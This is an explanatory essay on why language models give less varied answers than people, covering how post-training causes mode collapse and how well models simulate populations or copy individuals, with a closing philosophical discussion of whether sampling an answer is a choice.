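Models wrote about four times as much as people did, which could have distorted the scores. Davey and colleagues therefore also counted the four-character runs that two answers shared, and cut all answers to 500 characters. Single models were still more repetitive than people in every language.

When different models were compared, Basque was the only language in which two people's answers were more alike than two models' answers. This may be due more to the models' poor Basque than to Basque speakers. Davey and colleagues found that some of the smallest models produced incoherent text in languages other than English, and such text lowers similarity without adding ideas. Basque was also one of the three languages into which models translated worst.

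Comparing one model with several people is right for the population question, because a researcher who replaces 1,000 respondents with 1,000 runs of one model is relying on that model to vary as much as they do. The comparison may still seem unfair, because there are only three answers per request and nobody can run a person again with a new random number.

### Examples and ratings

When a model's output concentrates on one or a few answers, researchers call it mode collapse, after the mode, the statistical term for the most common value. Jiang and colleagues name pretraining data as one possible cause, while other researchers point to the examples, ratings and rewards that developers use in post-training.

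Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example replies. The penalty is the same as in pretraining, so the model now learns to match the spread of the examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that this training has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's output. Depending on the model and the data, the output can be more or less varied than the examples.

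Assistants' answers vary less when the examples they learn from are alike. One version of Olmo 3, a family of models with published training data, learned from 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno on why models write so many stories about a lighthouse and someone called Elias. They traced the pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

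Human ratings can narrow answers as well. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that the people who compare replies for developers tend to prefer familiar text, as psychologists would expect. When two replies are equally correct, raters lean towards the one to which the base model gave a higher probability. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that collecting more ratings doesn't help, because a larger sample only measures the same preference more accurately.

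### The arithmetic of rewards

Developers turn such ratings into a reward and train the model to earn as much of it as possible. To stop it drifting too far, they often subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the new model and the one they started from. The training then maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result. Each answer's new probability is proportional to

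old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the starting model matches the town exactly, and raters slightly prefer "yes", giving it a reward of 1 and the other two answers 0.9. The table shows the best result for three penalty strengths.

| β | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.996 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

With a weak penalty, a difference of a tenth in reward all but silences 40 per cent of the town.

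The formula also shows the effect of a preference for familiar text. If the reward rises with the logarithm of an answer's old probability, the new probabilities are the old ones raised to some power above 1 and rescaled so that they sum to 1. When that power is 2, the town's figures become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, the same as setting the temperature to 0.5.

Equal rewards don't restore variety either. If "yes" was twice as likely as "no" before training and both get the same reward, it stays twice as likely. Keeping that ratio suits a poll, but among longer texts, one phrasing may start out a thousand times more likely than another that is just as good, and it will stay that way. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), shows that common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, tend to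 define a target concentrated on a few answers, so even training that works perfectly would produce a model whose answers vary little.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, but only in the sense that every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. The answers can still vary much less than before. In the last row of the table, every answer also keeps a probability above zero, yet a pollster who asked 1,000 times would hear "not sure" about once instead of 100 times.

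*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to the goal of maximising average reward, not to the penalty, which only resists it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a practical problem for tasks in which an answer is either right or wrong. A real network can't represent the ideal distribution exactly, so when β is small, training favours whichever achievable distribution gives correct answers more often, even if it leaves out most of the possible correct answers.

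### Which stage matters most

Olmo 3's developers published a version of the model from after each stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used these versions to measure where variety disappears. They generated 16 replies to each prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured how much the replies differed in content. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

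| Version | Example replies | Preferred replies | Rewards for correct results | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think, which reasons before answering, lost most of its variety when it was trained on examples written by two models. Developers built Instruct by taking Think after this stage and training it on examples from more sources. This restored some variety, but the preference stage then removed much of it. On a set of conversations about contested values, which is close to what a pollster cares about, Think lost 78 per cent of its variety.

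Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, and a model that makes fewer mistakes gives more uniform answers. To account for this, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. Only 38 per cent of the narrowing remained on one set of short programming problems, but 83 per cent remained on a test of following instructions. This correction doesn't apply to opinions about the high street, where the less common answers aren't errors.

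The reward stage had less effect on diversity overall than one might expect from the arithmetic, even though the developers of Think and Instruct used no KL penalty at that stage. On primary school mathematics, however, it lowered Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37 per cent of the base model's, presumably because the rewards favoured one standard way of solving each problem.

Parikh also finds that training on example replies, known as supervised fine-tuning, has the largest effect. He compared open models at successive stages of training with the 105 models in the census. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave the most common answer in the census 23 per cent of the time. This rose to 54 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed afterwards. Some of the increase only reflects the model learning to answer a question at all. The base version never gave "serendipity"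 in 199 attempts, but after fine-tuning it was the model's most frequent word, at 14 per cent. Later stages reduced this to 2 per cent.

According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Liu reached the opposite conclusion, that supervised fine-tuning preserves diversity and preference training reduces it. Liu counted the distinct meanings among a model's repeated answers, while Parikh counted matching words, so they may have measured different things. Another possible reason, based on Olmo 3, is that preference training can only remove variety that remains after fine-tuning on examples, so which stage appears to reduce diversity depends on the data developers used before preference training. This seems more likely than an error by either team. Whichever stage is responsible, answers narrow most on questions where people disagree. In SimBench, too, instruction tuning helped on questions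 with a common answer and hurt on the most divisive ones.

### Lost or only unused

An assistant that always says "oak" may no longer have other trees among its likely answers, or it may still have them but not use them. Parikh's results from inside the open models suggest that both happen to some extent. He took the six most common census answers in each category and measured the probability that each base model gave them. After pretraining, the census favourite was already the most probable of the six in 56 to 68 per cent of categories (chance would give 17 per cent). Fine-tuning didn't raise that share, but in the largest model it moved far more of the probability onto the favourite.

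Assistants also retain a good deal of information about how answers vary. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) makes this point and attributes the failure of many simulated surveys to drawing one answer per call, because that answer is nearly the same every time. Grief-Albert and colleagues' poll results fit this explanation.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy uses that knowledge. The user asks for several answers with a probability for each, instead of asking for one answer many times, and a program draws from the list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee. A request for one joke is most likely to produce the most typical joke, whereas the likeliest reply to a request for five is a list of different ones. Zhang and colleagues report that the method produces varied answers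 where direct requests keep returning the same one. In a poll, however, the program would be sampling from percentages the model had estimated, so the result could be no better than that estimate.

Simply asking for originality has less effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, one of which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the strongest rewording, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent of the replies they could classify to about 34 per cent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a rise that could be due to chance. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, two new favourites replaced the usual one, with durian making up 44 per cent of the answers and rambutan 34 per cent.

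Raising the temperature would exactly undo the squaring in the earlier example, but it would not exactly undo the effect of a reward that singles out one answer. In the last row of the table of rewards, a temperature high enough to bring "yes" back down to 0.60 would leave "no" at 0.22 and "not sure" at 0.18, whereas the town's figures are 0.30 and 0.10.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training can't, on their own, fix the lack of variety in answers. Their evidence is that Think's answers stayed just as uniform when they suppressed its written reasoning. This shows that the written reasoning didn't cause the uniformity, but they didn't test asking for several answers, so the experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion.

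Changing the training is more thorough, but it can lower quality. RL-Zero, which skipped the examples and preferences, kept nearly all of the base model's variety in creative writing, but judges preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97 per cent for Think's and Instruct's. GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, a change to reward training that aims at a target with several peaks instead of one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that common answers are rewarded less.

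More varied answers don't necessarily vary the way people's do, though. Without a KL penalty, dividing rewards this way makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward. If all three answers about the high street were equally acceptable, the model would give each one a third of the time, even though the town's opinions are less evenly split. A pollster would do better with the approach in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, where further training moves a model's spread towards that of a chosen set of texts, whether the model was too varied or not varied enough, but someone must first collect those texts from the right people.

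### More text, same assistant

The argument that enough human text yields human variety is about pretraining, but most of this evidence is about later training. A base model could match the town perfectly and still become an assistant that says "yes" 996 times in 1,000. More pretraining text wouldn't prevent that, because the later stages reward something other than matching people. The argument may therefore hold for base models but fail for the assistants that most people, and many researchers, use.

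In the 14 census categories with full human data, the models and the students shared a favourite in only 5. Base models already lean towards the census favourites, so some of their preferences probably differ from people's even before post-training. More text from the same sources would be unlikely to correct these differences.

Better models don't reliably vary more either. Davey and colleagues found that the better a model translated into a language, the further its variety in that language fell short of people's. Their study was observational, so it doesn't show that competence causes uniformity. In the census, successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more alike in their answers, while some recent Claude models moved away from the rest. The trend across all the families largely disappeared when Parikh compared only models of the same class.

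The text that future models learn from may also be less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI improved individual stories but made them more similar. If people publish more AI-assisted writing, a larger corpus may add little variety.

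## Whether one individual can be copied

An assistant that says "yes" 996 times in 1,000 can't stand in for a town, but it could still copy one resident well. Ruth Keller also gives the same answer every time. To copy her, a model has to give the answers she would give. Researchers have often tested this with measures on which a model can score well without any information about her.

### The average answer

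Suppose four residents rate how far they agree with three statements, from 0 to 100.

| | The high street needs trees | The council listens | Ban cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Florist | 90 | 30 | 70 |
| Teacher | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| Nurse | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Average | 80 | 30 | 50 |

A program that predicts 80, 30 and 50 for everybody is wrong by 8.3 points on average. One common measure of accuracy is 100 minus the average error, which gives this program 91.7. Suppose a second program predicts the differences between residents exactly, but every prediction is 10 points too high. It scores only 90, although its predictions correctly identify Keller as the one who dislikes the ban.

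Correlations can mislead in the same way. The correlation between Keller's three answers and the three averages is 0.92, because she, like everyone else, prefers trees to the council. To test whether a program can tell the residents apart, a researcher has to compare predictions with answers across people, one statement at a time. The first program can't tell them apart on the ban, since it predicts 50 for all four.

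People also don't always repeat their answers. Researchers therefore ask them the same questions twice and divide the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If a model matches 68 per cent of Keller's answers and she repeats 80 per cent of them two weeks later, its normalised accuracy is 0.85. Normalising allows for people changing their answers, but it doesn't solve the first problem, because it also raises the score of a program that gives everyone the average answer.

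### Two hours of interview

The figure of 0.85, the best-known result in this field, comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, on topics from their childhood to their views on policing. The participants then answered a personality questionnaire and 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. They also played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. For each person, the researchers built an agent by putting the whole interview transcript into GPT-4o's prompt and telling the model to answer as that person.

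The agents built from interviews matched 68.85 per cent of the participants' survey answers, while the participants repeated 81.25 per cent of their own. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71, and agents given a paragraph the person had written about themselves reached 0.70. The interview therefore raised normalised accuracy by about 0.15.

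A revised version of the paper repeats the work with Claude Opus 5.5 and leaves out 27 survey questions that were too close to questions in the interview. Its most relevant comparison is with a program that gives everyone the most common answer to each question and is right 59.3 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage of survey answers each kind of agent matched.

| What the agent had | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
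|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| Interview | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 68.3 | 72.8 |

Given only demographic details, GPT-4o had a normalised accuracy of 0.71, which was worse than guessing the most common answer to each question. The agents with the most information did much better. Participants repeated 79.5 per cent of their own answers when asked this set of questions again, and the best agents closed two thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching that consistency.

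Park and colleagues also compared the agents with a model given no information about the person. Agents given demographic details matched this model's answers 75 per cent of the time and the real person's 61 per cent of the time. For agents given the interview and survey, the figures were 64 and 73 per cent. This is good evidence that the agents' answers reflected something about the individuals.

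Much of what the agents had learned was biography. The interviews contained the answer to about one scored question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. In the first analysis, GPT-4o's agents were right about marital status 97 per cent of the time but about spending on roads only 44 per cent, where the correlation across people was 0.14. A copy of Keller should get her marital status right, but an average that includes such questions can be high even if the copy predicts most of her opinions poorly.

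On the economic games, the interviews didn't improve predictions. With choices scaled from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice gave an error of 0.28. Opus agents given interviews had the same error, and agents given both interviews and surveys did slightly worse, at 0.29. A smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on the participants' own answers had the lowest error, 0.24, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

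Park and two of his co-authors have since founded a company that develops simulations of this kind. They collected the data and did the first analysis before founding it, and revised the paper afterwards.

### Twins compared with the average

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compares the average answer with models' predictions from four earlier projects. For one, Twin-2K-500, Olivier Toubia and colleagues asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions and built a digital twin of each person from the answers. For another, Tianyi Peng and colleagues tested twins of people from the same pool on 19 new studies, 18 of which Ahn and colleagues could use. The other two projects used GPT-3 on an American election study (Argyle and colleagues) and a Qwen model fine-tuned on social science experiments.

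| Project | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Individual differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| New studies with the same pool | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Election study | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

For the last column, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the predictions and the real answers, then squared the correlation between the two sets of differences. A model that predicted exactly how each person differed from the average would score 100 per cent.

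There are two reasonable objections to using the average answer as the comparison in the accuracy columns, though neither applies to the last column. Calculating the average requires other people's answers to the same question, which someone with a new question doesn't have. A model can also be less accurate than the average because it misjudges what people in general think, even if it correctly predicts how one person differs from them. When Ahn and colleagues corrected for the model's errors about the averages in the new studies, the 4.4 per cent rose only to 5.7 per cent.

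The models' predictions did capture something about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues paired each person with another participant's predictions, the 4.4 per cent fell to at most 0.036 per cent. But the predictions captured only a small part of what could be predicted. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, so Ahn and colleagues could separate stable differences between people from chance. About 61 per cent of the variation around the average was stable, which is the most any predictor could explain, and the twins explained 5.3 per cent.

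Most of the stable part is specific to each question. Some people agree more than others with almost everything, but that tendency accounted for only 6.4 of the 61 points. The other 54.8 came from differences like those of Keller, who agrees with her neighbours about trees and disagrees with them about cars. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent of this question-specific part, while the model recovered about 10 per cent.

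The same distinction explains why two teams reached opposite conclusions about the same twins. Toubia and co-authors reported good accuracy relative to people's own consistency. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction, the twins reached 89.0 per cent of that consistency, while predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6 per cent. Peng and co-authors, in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, instead calculated the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones for each question, which averaged only about 0.20.

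Other models show the same pattern. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six models on 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500, and the models' accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 per cent. Correlations between predicted and actual answers were medium to large across one person's answers, but mostly below 0.30 across people on one question. For about half the tasks, the correlations across people were within the range of a random baseline. The models also guessed too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones, as a program that always predicts the average would.

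Park and colleagues' agents predicted people's answers better than the most common answer did, while these twins did worse than the average. The difference in questions is probably an important reason. On ten questions about support for policies, the twins in Ahn and colleagues' analysis recovered question-specific differences amounting to 13.4 per cent of the variation. On 29 others they recovered 0.4 per cent, although people's answers were nearly as stable on those questions. The General Social Survey covers work, family, religion and politics, which people also talk about in a two-hour interview about their lives.

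### Friends, strangers and experts

A questionnaire can't show whether a copy of Keller sounds like her. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls Park and colleagues' result the strongest evidence so far that a copy can resemble a particular person. It adds that the test covered recorded answers, not conversation judged by people close to the person, and that it didn't follow anyone over a long period.

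Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, asked people who knew the person. A volunteer gave them about ten years of private messages, 72,652 in all, and wrote replies to 60 prompts. Half the prompts were everyday conversation, such as a question about recent news, and half asked for opinions and preferences. The researchers then had versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, reply to the same prompts as the volunteer. They used several methods:

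- fine-tuning on the messages;
- retrieval, which finds relevant old messages and puts them in the prompt;
- a memory system that also supplies past material in the prompt;
- fine-tuning combined with either retrieval or memory.

Judges saw the real reply mixed with the five imitations and ranked all six by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven judges who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years put the real reply first more often than any imitation. Its lead over the best imitation, which combined memory and fine-tuning, was statistically significant. Five other judges, strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer, preferred the replies from the memory system without fine-tuning to the volunteer's own.

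The friends had a low opinion of that method. With memory or retrieval alone, the model tended to write in its own fluent, chatty manner, and strangers had no reason to think this was out of character. A copy can therefore convince strangers without convincing people who know the person. This matters for Ruth Keller, who would be buying a model of her father and would judge it much more strictly than the company's other customers.

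Fine-tuning was better at style, such as short replies and informal phrasing, and helped most in everyday conversation. Retrieval and memory were better at facts and settled opinions. When asked about films, the fine-tuned model named mysteries and science fiction in the right tone, while the one with retrieval mentioned *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like the volunteer. Retrieval combined with fine-tuning ranked above fine-tuning alone in 61 per cent of comparisons and above retrieval alone in 69 per cent.

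Guo and colleagues used one volunteer, seven friends and a small model, so their study can't show what the best current systems would achieve. Their ranking of methods is more useful than the failure, because the ranking has a clear explanation. Old messages in a prompt give the model information about what the volunteer likes, and training on thousands of messages changes how it writes.

The experiment on Dennett that Annoni and colleagues cite used experts instead of friends. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel with David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser, describes it. For each of ten questions, judges tried to pick Dennett's own answer from a set of five, the rest of which came from a fine-tuned GPT-3. Twenty-five experts on his work were right 51 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 20 per cent, and the researchers had expected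 80. Readers of a philosophy blog did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did little better than chance. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

Annoni and colleagues are right that experts could tell Dennett's answers from the model's. But the experts were wrong almost half the time, even though they knew his work well and the model was only GPT-3. On balance, the result suggests that a model can learn a philosopher's public manner and positions. It is weaker evidence about whether a model could copy Dennett as his friends knew him, because published books contain little of how he talked in private.

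### One model for everybody

A model given no information about a person can predict their choices better than another person does. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) wrote short accounts of 28 complete lives, with jobs, families, hobbies and deaths. They varied details such as income and age at death, then showed people two lives at a time and asked which they would prefer for themselves. Their main analysis covers 2,907 Americans and nearly 30,000 choices. They gave GPT-5.4 the same choices before the human results were public, so it couldn't have read them.

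Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66 per cent of the time when it answered directly, and about 68 per cent when it reasoned first. The model's answer was therefore a better guide to one person's choice than another person's answer was.

The model doesn't need to know anything about Keller to do this. Always picking the more popular life works like answering "yes" for everyone in the town, which agrees with residents more often than varied answers do. People also answer carelessly. When the same person saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74 per cent of the time, whereas GPT-5.4 nearly always repeated its choice. Abdel Haq and colleagues use a simple model of choice to separate careless answers from real differences in preference. They estimate that people answered as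 if at random 30 per cent of the time, that an average of 20 per cent of people preferred the less popular life, and that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86 to 92 per cent of pairs.

Their estimates also imply that a program that always knew the majority's preference would match about 71 per cent of people's choices, and one that knew each person's own preference would match about 85 per cent. Knowing how a person such as Keller differs from a typical American could therefore add about 14 percentage points. GPT-5.4 matches less than 71 per cent of choices.

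Abdel Haq and colleagues do not claim to have copied anyone, and say they cannot establish the preferences of specific individuals. Economists want to know how much income people would give up for a longer life, and on that question the paper's result is impressive. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, its estimate was within 50 per cent of the human one. For estimating this, a model that consistently indicates what most people would choose is more useful than many erratic copies of individuals.

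### More about the person or a larger model

In Park and colleagues' table, giving the agent an interview and survey instead of demographic details raised accuracy by about 12 points with either model, while switching from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised it by about 4. GPT-4o with an interview did better than Opus 5.5 with only demographic details. The newer model's advantage was about the same however much personal information the agent had, so it wasn't noticeably better at using that information. Part of the advantage may come from consistency, because GPT-4o's answers varied more from run to run. After Park and colleagues corrected for this, they could no longer distinguish the two models on the survey.

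Ahn and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. In the 18 new studies, the same model explained 0.10 per cent of individual differences with no description, 2.19 per cent with demographic details and 4.44 per cent with the full record. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the other models they compared explained between 2.19 and 3.44 per cent, less than the older GPT-4.1 did with the full record.

More data helps only if it bears on the question. When Park and colleagues removed 80 per cent of each interview at random, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Zhang and Ma found that a selection of personality-related answers predicted a person's responses to a personality questionnaire almost as well as everything on record. In the life-preferences study, adding demographic details and eight answers about attitudes to things such as work, money and risk made no meaningful difference.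 Two smaller OpenAI models did worse than GPT-5.4 in that study, as one would expect if the task mainly required knowing what most people want.

A longer description can even make predictions less accurate. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, tested personas for predicting user behaviour in marketing. Personas with only an age and gender were 61.8 per cent accurate, compared with 50.7 per cent for detailed customer profiles written by experts. But those profiles describe types of customer, whereas an interview with Keller contains details that are true of her. The extra detail in the profiles may have been wrong about the people whose behaviour the researchers wanted to predict.

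The records also contain information that the language models did not use. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to the same records. It explained 9.0 per cent of individual differences in the new studies and 15.4 per cent in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models. The regression had an advantage because it used other participants' answers to each question to estimate how the records related to those answers. Even so, a language model that better captured how one opinion goes with another could have used some of this information. Better models may therefore still help, but probably more through knowledge of how people differ than through general ability.

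Fine-tuning on human answers hasn't yet supplied that knowledge. In the new studies, it widened the spread of the twins' answers from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, so the twins disagreed with each other about as much as people do. But they became worse at predicting who held which opinion, and the question-specific differences they recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 per cent of the variation.

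### From recorded answers to new ones

Of the five standards for a facsimile, matching a population's spread is the one that copies of individuals could meet as a by-product, but current copies don't reliably meet it. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) find that simulated people can combine answers in ways that real people don't, even when each answer on its own is about as common as it should be. Repeating what one person is on record as saying is much easier, since it takes only a search of the record.

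Current systems only partly meet the third standard, which is to answer as the person would in new situations. Park and colleagues' agents come closest, on survey questions about matters the person has discussed. Results are much weaker when the questions are further from the record. The Qwen model fine-tuned on social science experiments explained 7.6 per cent of individual differences in studies it had trained on, but only 0.7 per cent in 40 studies it hadn't seen. A second version explained 1.8 per cent in the new studies, but GPT-4o-mini also did better than the first version there, without any such training. Someone would want a copy of Otto for new questions like the car ban.

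There is little sign that the copies reach their answers by the same process as the person. Zhang and Ma tested whether twins reproduced 16 well-known effects in human judgement, such as being influenced by an irrelevant number. Depending on the model, they reproduced between 5 and 11. People who see a misleading figure before being asked how many African countries there are tend to answer closer to that figure, but three of the models nearly always gave the correct number, 54. When asked about a vaccine with a small risk, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse it, but with five of the models, only 0.2 to 9.4 per cent of twins did. In Park and colleagues' economic games, the agents' choices were also closer than people's to those that earn the most money. A company could presumably train a twin to make such mistakes, but the twin would then make them because they were in its training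 data, not for Otto's reasons.

None of these experiments bears on the last standard, being the very same subject.

Copying a person is also difficult because people change over time. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, adding older messages brought the model's wording closer to the volunteer's up to about eight years back, after which the likeness levelled off and slightly declined. Older messages may no longer reflect what the volunteer is like. Telling a model the date may not be enough to solve this problem. Zhang and Ma gave twins dates and news from different stages of the Covid-19 pandemic, and although the models usually recognised the information, their predictions of what people thought at the time didn't consistently improve. A company that had all of Otto's letters would still have to get the model to answer as Otto would have in 2015, and not as he would have in 1998, when he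 held a different view about closing the street on Saturdays.

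## Whether drawing an answer from a distribution is a choice

Suppose the company solves that problem, and its model of Otto outputs "no" when asked about the car ban. Otto would have made up his mind, but the program drew its answer at random according to a set of probabilities. In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Keshet argues that picking an answer this way is not choosing it.

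### Keshet's five steps

His conclusion is about moral responsibility, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Commitment requires intrinsic intentionality, which means that the agent's thoughts are about something for the agent itself, and the capacity to take actions as one's own.
3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
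4. Language models lack both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take actions as their own.
5. So language models can't bear moral responsibility.

For the first step, Keshet contrasts a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. We ask only the deceiver to answer for what happened, because only the deceiver was committed to doing it. For the second step, he gives the example of someone who breaks a promise. She can recognise that she broke it, and can own up to that or disown the promise. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means nothing to it. In the third step, Keshet takes free will to consist of acting for reasons and controlling what one does, and he doesn't require that anyone's actions be unpredictable.

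These three steps are philosophical, and no experiment on a language model could refute them, but people can reject them. List would dispute the third step, because he thinks free will requires only intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. He could still accept the conclusion, because he also thinks responsibility requires more than free will. A model might then choose its answers without being responsible for them, so Keshet's argument is better suited to questions of blame than of choice.

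Keshet takes the philosophical part of the fourth step from Searle and Harnad, so it depends on their arguments about symbols. The rest describes how models work, which researchers can check. He writes that developers use sampling only after training, and that training captures statistical regularities in language. Both statements are true of pretraining, but when developers reward a model for correct results, the model first samples its own attempts, and training then makes the successful ones more likely. Current assistants have therefore learned from the outcomes of their own answers as well as from human text. Keshet's description leaves this out, although learning this way doesn't give the assistants commitments.

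He also claims that models don't respond to reasons, even when they write out several lines of argument and pick one. In his view, they pick by likelihood, by consistency or by a score that someone else has defined, without recognising any of the arguments as a reason. He relies on this claim to answer two of the objections he considers.

One objection comes from compatibilists, many of whom count an action as free if it responds to reasons. Keshet agrees that free will doesn't require indeterminism, but replies that models fail the compatibilists' test because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. If experiments showed that a model's answers did depend on reasons, he would have to rely entirely on the requirement that an agent regard its actions as its own. Another objection is that models produce good moral arguments. Keshet answers that a model may say that people ought to keep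 promises and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two. People do this too, so Keshet needs evidence that models are worse at reconciling such claims.

His answer to functionalists is less successful. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, in neurons or in anything else. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists care about what happens between input and output, which is why they can reject Block's lookup table. Keshet adds that even the right internal organisation would not be enough without meaning and authorship. That may be true, but it repeats his second step and gives functionalists no new reason to accept it. He similarly answers defenders of the intentional stance that good predictions don't make a system's supposed beliefs mean anything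 to it.

### The number 0.72

Whatever one thinks of these replies, Keshet is right that randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an answer. With the town's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the random number 0.72 gives "no", while 0.41 would have given "yes". The number comes from a generator outside the network and would have been the same for any other question. So considerations about cars, deliveries or clean air don't explain why one run ends in "yes" and another in "no".

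A resident who can't decide might roll a die after settling that a five or a six means "no". If she rolls a five, she chose to roll the die and chose the odds, but she didn't choose the result. In the model's case, a developer or user decided to draw at random and set the temperature, and the network supplied only the odds.

Those odds are the more promising place to look for anything like an opinion about the high street, because their ranking is the same in every run. The network ranks "yes" above "no" and "no" above "not sure" at every temperature, including zero, where the answers stop varying. The differences between runs are poor evidence of freedom, because they come from the random number, the one part of the process that the network doesn't influence.

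So very different sources can produce the same varied set of answers. A thousand residents who have each thought about the ban can produce 600 votes for it, 300 against and 100 abstentions. A program that stores three numbers and has no information about streets can produce the same totals. Uniform answers don't count against freedom, since Ruth Keller chooses her answer even though she gives the same one every time. Repeated sampling shows how likely the network is to give each answer. If that changes when someone tells the model that the bakery's deliveries have moved to the back entrance, we learn something about what controls the answer, which the spread alone doesn't show.

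### Alice and the ten thousand replays

Human decisions may depend on chance as well. Van Inwagen (2009), in *The Powers of Rational Beings*, asks what would happen if God restored the world to its state at noon on 11 March 1893 and let it run again. If determinism is true, everything would happen exactly as before, including both world wars. If it is false, history might take another path. Libertarians, in the philosophical rather than the political sense, think that people have free will and that it requires more than one path to be open.

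In 2000, van Inwagen used the same device to raise a problem for libertarians, now known as the rollback argument. Buchak sets it out in *Free Acts and Chance*. Alice is deciding whether to lie, nothing determines what she will do, and she lies. God then returns the universe to the moment before her decision, again and again. In Buchak's illustration, Alice lies in 35 of the first 100 replays, 326 of the first 1,000 and 3,076 of the first 10,000. The argument then takes three steps:

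1. As the replays continue, the share of lies settles at some number, here 0.3.
2. If so, Alice had a 30 per cent chance of lying each time, including the time she really did.
3. An act with a definite chance of this kind isn't free, because it is like the toss of a biased coin.

As Shabo explains in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, van Inwagen believes in free will, even though he thinks determinism would rule it out and can't see how indeterminism leaves room for it.

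Anyone can carry out the replays with a language model. A researcher enters the same prompt many times, the network computes the same scores each time, and "no" comes up in 30 per cent of the runs. The first two steps, which are guesses about Alice, are true of the model because the program computes a probability of 0.3 for "no" and uses it to draw the answer.

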